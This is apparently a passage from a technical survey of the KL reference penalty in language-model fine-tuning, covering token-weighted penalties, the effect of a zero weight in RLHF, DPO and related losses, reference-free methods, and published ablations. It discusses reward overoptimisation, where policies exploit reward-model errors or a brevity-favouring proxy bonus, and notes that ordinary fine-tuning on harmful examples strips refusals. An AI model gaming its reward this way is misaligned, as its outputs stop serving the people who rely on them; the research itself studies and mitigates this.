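The gradient of this loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\ell_t)$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. In the experiments, $\beta_t$ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After a token's log-probability has risen by 3 nats, the factor is 0.37 for the first token, 0.005 for the next four and 0.85 for later ones. Fine-tuning can therefore still teach new content but can do little to change the opening. In the same experiments, models trained this way on harmful examples kept most of their refusals, while ordinary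 fine-tuning largely removed them.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, instead loosen the constraint where the reference model is uncertain. They trained a small language model by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, where a few critical tokens decide whether the final answer is right. The weaker penalty made exploration at those tokens more efficient.

A uniform penalty can outweigh the reward for the correct choice at such a token. If the reference model gives the right digit a probability of 5%, a policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 20, or about 3 nats, at that position. At $\beta=0.4$ the penalty is 1.2, which exceeds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Lowering $\beta_t$ to 0.1 at that position reduces the penalty to 0.3.

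The two approaches are compatible because they are designed for training signals of different reliability. A program can check a sum, whereas fine-tuning data may contain harmful examples. Preference rewards are somewhere in between. The reference model's uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which tokens need a weaker penalty. If the reference model is confidently wrong about a digit, a penalty based on its uncertainty stays strong where the policy most needs to change.

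## Setting the weight to zero

Some developers go further than loosening the reference penalty at a few tokens and remove it everywhere by setting its weight to zero. This also means they don't have to run the reference model during reinforcement learning. Published results conflict on whether removing the penalty does harm. Part of the confusion arises because setting the weight to zero removes the restraint in one formula but stops all learning in another.

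| Formula | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a reference penalty | $\beta=0$ | Any mixture of the best-scoring answers is optimal |
| Reward with a reference penalty | $\beta\to 0$ | The best-scoring answers keep their reference odds |
| DPO | $\beta=0$ | The loss is constant and the policy stays where it is |
| DPO | $\beta$ just above 0 | The loss favours very large margins |
| TDPO2 | $\alpha=0$ | Ordinary DPO |
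| TR-DPO, soft update | $\alpha=0$ | The reference model stays fixed |
| TR-DPO, soft update | $\alpha=1$ | The margin is zero at every step and the push never fades |
| PPO and GRPO | $\beta=0$ | Clipping remains |

### The penalised objective

At $\beta=0$ the objective is just the average reward. A policy is optimal if it gives only the best-scoring answers, in any proportion. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves a version of this for unfinished answers. From any prefix an optimal policy can reach, the policy's expected reward equals the highest reward any continuation can earn.

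If $\beta$ falls towards zero without reaching it, the penalised solution removes every answer that scores below the best but leaves the odds among the best ones unchanged. Let $S$ be the set of best-scoring answers and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)$ their total probability under the reference model. Every policy that gives only answers from $S$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,S)\big).$$

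The limiting policy makes the last term zero, so it is the closest to the reference model among all policies with the highest reward. At exactly $\beta=0$, all of these policies have the same objective value. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only A and B are correct. The limiting policy gives A 86% of the time and B 14%, at a distance of 0.36 nats from the reference model. A policy that always gives B is equally good at $\beta=0$, but it is 2.30 nats away. Which of the highest-reward policies training reaches then depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

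By the same formula, the distance to the optimum depends on the kind of reward. An automatic checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)$ is the reference model's chance of solving the problem. If that chance is 25%, the policy has to move only 1.39 nats to reach perfect accuracy. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so $S$ usually contains a single answer. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of $e^{-100}$, the optimum is 100 nats away.

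A positive weight can also lose its force during training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) considers a model that may decline to answer and that answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned score. If $v_0$ is the reference model's score, the slope of the usual KL penalty is

$$\beta\,\sigma'(v)\,(v-v_0),$$

and $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks towards zero as the model comes to answer always or never. For a reference model that answers half the time, the pull back towards it is $0.21\beta$ at $v=-2$ but only $0.015\beta$ at $v=-6$, where the policy answers 0.25% of the time. The paper concludes that the penalty provides no restoring force just where the policy is collapsing. But the gradient of the reward contains the same factor, so the best value of $v$ does not change. A policy that has overshot it simply takes a very long time to come back. With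 the reference model first in the KL, the pull at $v=-6$ would be $0.50\beta$.

### DPO and its variants

The DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, equals $\log 2$ for every margin $m$ when $\beta=0$. Its gradient has $\beta$ as a factor, so the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same as the reference model, even if the developer set $\beta$ to zero to let the policy change more freely.

For a very small positive $\beta$,

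$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta m}{2},$$

and training pushes up the margin of every pair with the same force. At $\beta=0.001$ a pair with a margin of 100 nats still gets 95% of its initial push, while at $\beta=0.1$ it gets less than 0.01%. The whole gradient also shrinks with $\beta$, and plain gradient descent would therefore move slowly. But most trainers use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so takes steps of about the same length at both values. This explains why DPO does nothing at zero and yet can wreck a model just above it, as Liu and colleagues saw with Tülu 2 at $\beta=0.005$. In IPO the target margin, $1/(2\beta)$, is 500 nats at $\beta=0.001$ and has no value at zero.

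Setting $\alpha$ to zero in TDPO2, Zeng and colleagues' second token-level loss, removes the forward KL terms and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. The margin still depends on the reference model.

In TR-DPO's soft update, the reference model stays fixed at $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1$ it becomes a copy of the policy after every step, so the margin is zero whenever the trainer computes a gradient. The DPO gradient is then always

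$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big].$$

When the reference model is reset to the current policy before every step ($\alpha=1$), the recorded loss is always log 2, as in DPO with $\beta=0$. Unlike in DPO with $\beta=0$, the policy keeps changing, because the trainer treats the reference model as a constant when it differentiates. Apart from its scale, the gradient is the same as DPO's when $\beta$ is close to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not cover this setting in their comparison of soft updates on Pythia 2.8B, which tested $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 and found the best results at 0.5 to 0.6.

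Setting $\beta=0$ in PPO and GRPO removes the reference term and leaves the clipped objective unchanged. Removing the step limit is a separate change, and it led to collapse in several of the runs on mathematics. Setting DAR's mixing weight to zero drops the initial model but keeps the penalty for distance from the previous policy.

### Methods built without a reference model

Three preference losses never use a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced one of them in *SimPO*. It replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to win by a target $\gamma$:

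$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r|x)-\gamma\right).$$

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of this loss from an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. With $N$ possible answers, a policy's entropy equals $\log N$ minus its KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is a reference penalty whose reference model gives every possible answer equal probability. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reference gives a preference loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities. Çağatan and Akgün point out that dividing by length and adding $\gamma$ are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Setting $\beta=0$ in either the penalised objective or DPO does not give this loss.

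SimPO's loss hardly restrains the policy. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a modelled preference of 0.9 requires a gap of 1.6 nats per token, or about 320 nats between two answers of 200 tokens, whereas DPO at $\beta=0.1$ needs a margin of 22 nats. The restraint has to come from the training set-up, and Çağatan and Akgün's tests with Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries support this. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every $\gamma$ they tried, and a larger $\gamma$ made the overoptimisation worse. At $2\times10^{-7}$ SimPO worked much better. But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because one published SimPO recipe for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO.

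Çağatan and Akgün suggest that $\gamma$ stands in for the reference model. In DPO, $\beta\log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)\big)$ takes the place of $\gamma$, and in their DPO run the batch average of this log-ratio stayed within a narrow range. They also suggest that the reference model may set smaller targets for easy pairs and larger ones for hard pairs. The formula implies the reverse, since the target is high when the reference model already favours the chosen answer and negative when it favours the rejected one. In either case, the target sets how far apart the two answers should be but does not limit how far the policy moves on anything else.

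The other two methods anchor the policy more directly, with a supervised loss on the chosen answer. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed for machine translation, adds the ordinary supervised loss, $-\log\pi(y_c|x)$, to a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines a supervised loss with a term that compares the odds of the two answers. ORPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning when the weight on that term is zero. CPO becomes SimPO with $\gamma=0$ when its supervised term is removed and lengths are normalised.

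The supervised term penalises a fall in both probabilities, which DPO does not. In the earlier example of two policies with equal DPO losses, the chosen answer had a probability of 0.40 under one and 0.02 under the other. CPO's supervised loss is 0.92 for the first and 3.91 for the second, while SimPO's loss is the same for both if the two answers have the same length. However, the anchor is now the text of the chosen answers, and the supervised term is lowest for a policy that always reproduces that text, no matter how far this takes it from the starting model.

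### Learned rewards without a reference penalty

OpenAI's early work on learned rewards treated the penalty as necessary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) relied on it to keep text coherent while people judged only the style. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) varied the penalty's strength and found that summaries improved and then got worse as the policy optimised the reward model harder. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, included a weight of zero in its tests and reported that human ratings were poor at 0 and 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. Gao et al.'s runs without a penalty also ended in overoptimisation, although in their setting a penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL.

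Çağatan and Akgün provide the most detailed recent evidence. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO, which, like GRPO, scores each answer against others for the same prompt. One set of runs used a reference penalty with $\beta=0.05$, and the other replaced it with an entropy bonus, averaged over the answer's tokens, at six weights from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o mini compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

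Training with the reference penalty was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for all three sizes, but the results with the entropy bonus depended on the learning rate.

| Model | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | overoptimised | stable, better than the supervised model | |
| Pythia 2.8B | overoptimised | overoptimised | overoptimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | overoptimised | stable | |

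At 1B and the lower rate, a run with an entropy weight of zero did about as well as the others and improved on the supervised model, even though it had neither a reference penalty nor an entropy bonus. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a learned reward doing no visible harm without either term. At 2.8B, the policy was no better than the supervised model at any entropy weight.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the direction in which the bonus pushes the policy. A reference penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus gives a larger reward to any answer that has become less likely. In their runs, the bonus rose in the models that overoptimised and declined in the stable ones. The KL between successive policies also kept growing with the bonus but stayed bounded with the reference penalty.

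The comparison is uneven because the reference penalty applies to the whole answer, while the trainer divides the entropy bonus by the answer's length, which could reach 53 tokens. At that length, the largest entropy weight comes to 0.009 per nat, about a fifth of the weight on the reference penalty, so the runs with an entropy bonus had little restraint of any kind. The sign of the entropy term still mattered. With a small penalty on entropy instead of a bonus, Pythia 1B trained stably at $10^{-6}$ and its win rate came close to that of the run with a reference penalty. No version of the entropy penalty worked at 2.8B. Each setting had one run, so the odd position of the middle-sized model may be chance.

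### Checkable rewards without a reference penalty

Leaving out the penalty has become common in reasoning tasks, where a program checks the answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *DAPO*, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. They kept clipping but raised its upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reported steady gains from PPO with no KL term. These results show that such training can work without the penalty, but measuring the penalty's effect requires comparing runs that are otherwise identical.

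Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report such a comparison in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with three rewards. The first depended only on correctness, the second added a small bonus for answers shorter than the group's average, and the third added a "self-aligned" bonus for answers to which the policy assigns a much higher probability with the question than without it. Accuracy (in percent) and answer length (in tokens) are averages over five benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 41.5%.

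| Reward | Accuracy, $\beta=0.001$ | Accuracy, $\beta=0$ | Length, $\beta=0.001$ | Length, $\beta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4 | 54.0 | 763 | 779 |
| With length bonus | 52.6 | 52.8 | 572 | 634 |
| With self-aligned bonus | 54.1 | 53.3 | 602 | 560 |

All the differences in accuracy are small. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Han and colleagues infer that the policies without a penalty did not move far from the base model, but accuracy cannot establish this, since a policy can change a great deal and still answer correctly.

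The original penalty was also very weak. Suppose the base model solves a problem a quarter of the time. Reaching perfect accuracy would raise the average reward by 0.75 and require at least 1.39 nats of KL. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty on 1.39 nats is 0.0014, assuming the trainer averages the reward and the penalty over tokens in the same way. The experiment shows that removing a nearly inactive penalty changes little, but it can't show what a $\beta$ of 0.05 would have done.

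Accuracy fell with only one of the three rewards, the self-aligned bonus, and answers became shorter as well. Both changes would be expected if the penalty had been limiting how far the model exploited a proxy, because the bonus favours brief answers whether or not they are correct. A change of 0.8 points is weak evidence for that explanation. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result on tasks without a checker, where the reward depends on the probability the model gives to a known good answer. The model's written reasoning tended to shrink to almost nothing during training, and a larger KL weight helped preserve its length.

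### Why the results disagree

The most natural explanation is the quality of the reward. Optimising harder against an accurate checker produces more correct answers, but against a reward model it eventually exploits the model's errors. This fits two of the results: InstructGPT was rated poorly with the penalty weight at zero, and removing the penalty did no harm when the reward was based on correctness. But Pythia 1B improved without a penalty, which shows that a learned reward does not always cause problems.

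Checkers also differ from reward models in that their rewards have less effect on training as the policy improves. If all eight answers that GRPO samples for a problem are correct, every advantage is zero and that problem has no effect on the update. This happens 43% of the time when the policy solves the problem with probability 0.9, and 92% of the time at 0.99. A reward model gives different scores even to good answers, so training continues to change the policy. This difference is easy to confuse with accuracy, but it might by itself make a pass-or-fail reward safer to use without a penalty, even if the checker made some mistakes.

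The length of training also matters, but the number of passes over the data is a poor measure of it. The Qwen runs used each question nearly three times without harm, while some Pythia runs deteriorated within about one pass. The number of gradient steps times the average learning rate better indicates how far Adam can move the weights. The Qwen runs took two gradient steps on each of 500 batches, if they used every answer once. The Pythia runs took 16 gradient steps on each batch of 64 prompts, drawn from a dataset of more than 100,000 posts, while the learning rate declined to zero.

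| Run without a reference penalty | Steps × average learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, checker | 0.001 | stable |
| Pythia 1B and 6.9B, rate $10^{-6}$ | 0.013 | overoptimised |
| Pythia 1B and 6.9B, rate $10^{-7}$ | 0.0013 | stable |
| Pythia 2.8B, rate $5\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0006 | overoptimised |

The weights in the stable Pythia runs had about as much room to move as those in the Qwen runs, and the 1B and 6.9B models failed with ten times more. The stable runs may have stopped before the gold reward peaked. The 2.8B model does not fit this explanation, since it failed with less room than any of the others. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same weight change can alter one model's answers more than another's. They suggest that training length explains part of the disagreement and reward quality part of the rest.

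A third explanation is that runs described as unrestrained still have other restraints. Clipping was active in DAPO and in the runs of Han and colleagues. Clipping alone does not seem sufficient, because Çağatan and Akgün narrowed the clip range for Pythia 2.8B from 0.2 to 0.0001 and the policy still drifted and overoptimised, probably because clipping never affects the first gradient step of each batch. Lowering the learning rate rescued two of the three Pythia models. Early stopping can make a run look safe if the developer reports a checkpoint from before the decline, as Qi and colleagues openly did in their preference experiment.

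Low-rank updates train a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. This restricts the weights but does not limit the probabilities, though developers often expect it to keep a model close to its starting point. If $h$ is the network's final internal vector, adding a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ to the output layer changes the score of token $i$ by $u_i\,(v\cdot h)$. With large enough entries, this can make one token almost certain for every prompt where $v\cdot h$ is positive. None of the experiments above varied the rank, so they don't show whether a low rank gives any protection.

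### What a clean ablation must hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the reference penalty, an experimenter has to change only $\beta$ and keep the starting model, prompts, reward, optimiser, clip range, batch size, number of steps and any low-rank restriction the same. The penalty must also stay in either the reward or the loss across all runs, because the same KL estimate has different gradients in each. The experimenter needs to compare $\beta = 0$ with several positive values, including some large enough to limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

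The learning rate is the hardest setting to choose. A rate that suits a strong penalty may be too high without one, but using a separate rate for each run mixes the effect of the penalty with that of the learning rate, which also acts as a restraint. A full grid of penalty weights and learning rates avoids both problems. Testing all four on/off combinations of the penalty and the step limit would show whether one compensates for the absence of the other.

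Experimenters should also measure the zero-weight run's KL from the reference model, even though training no longer uses it, so that they can compare policies at equal KL as well as after equal numbers of steps. They should choose checkpoints by a rule set in advance, using data separate from the final test. That test should use a better judge than the training reward, measure output variety and the skills the model had before fine-tuning, and cover several random seeds.

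In DPO, no value of $\beta$ gives a training run without a penalty, because setting $\beta$ to zero also stops the model from learning from the preferences. One solution is to keep $\beta$ fixed and add an explicit KL penalty, computed on answers that the policy generates during training. The experimenter can then set the weight of that penalty to zero without disabling the preference loss.
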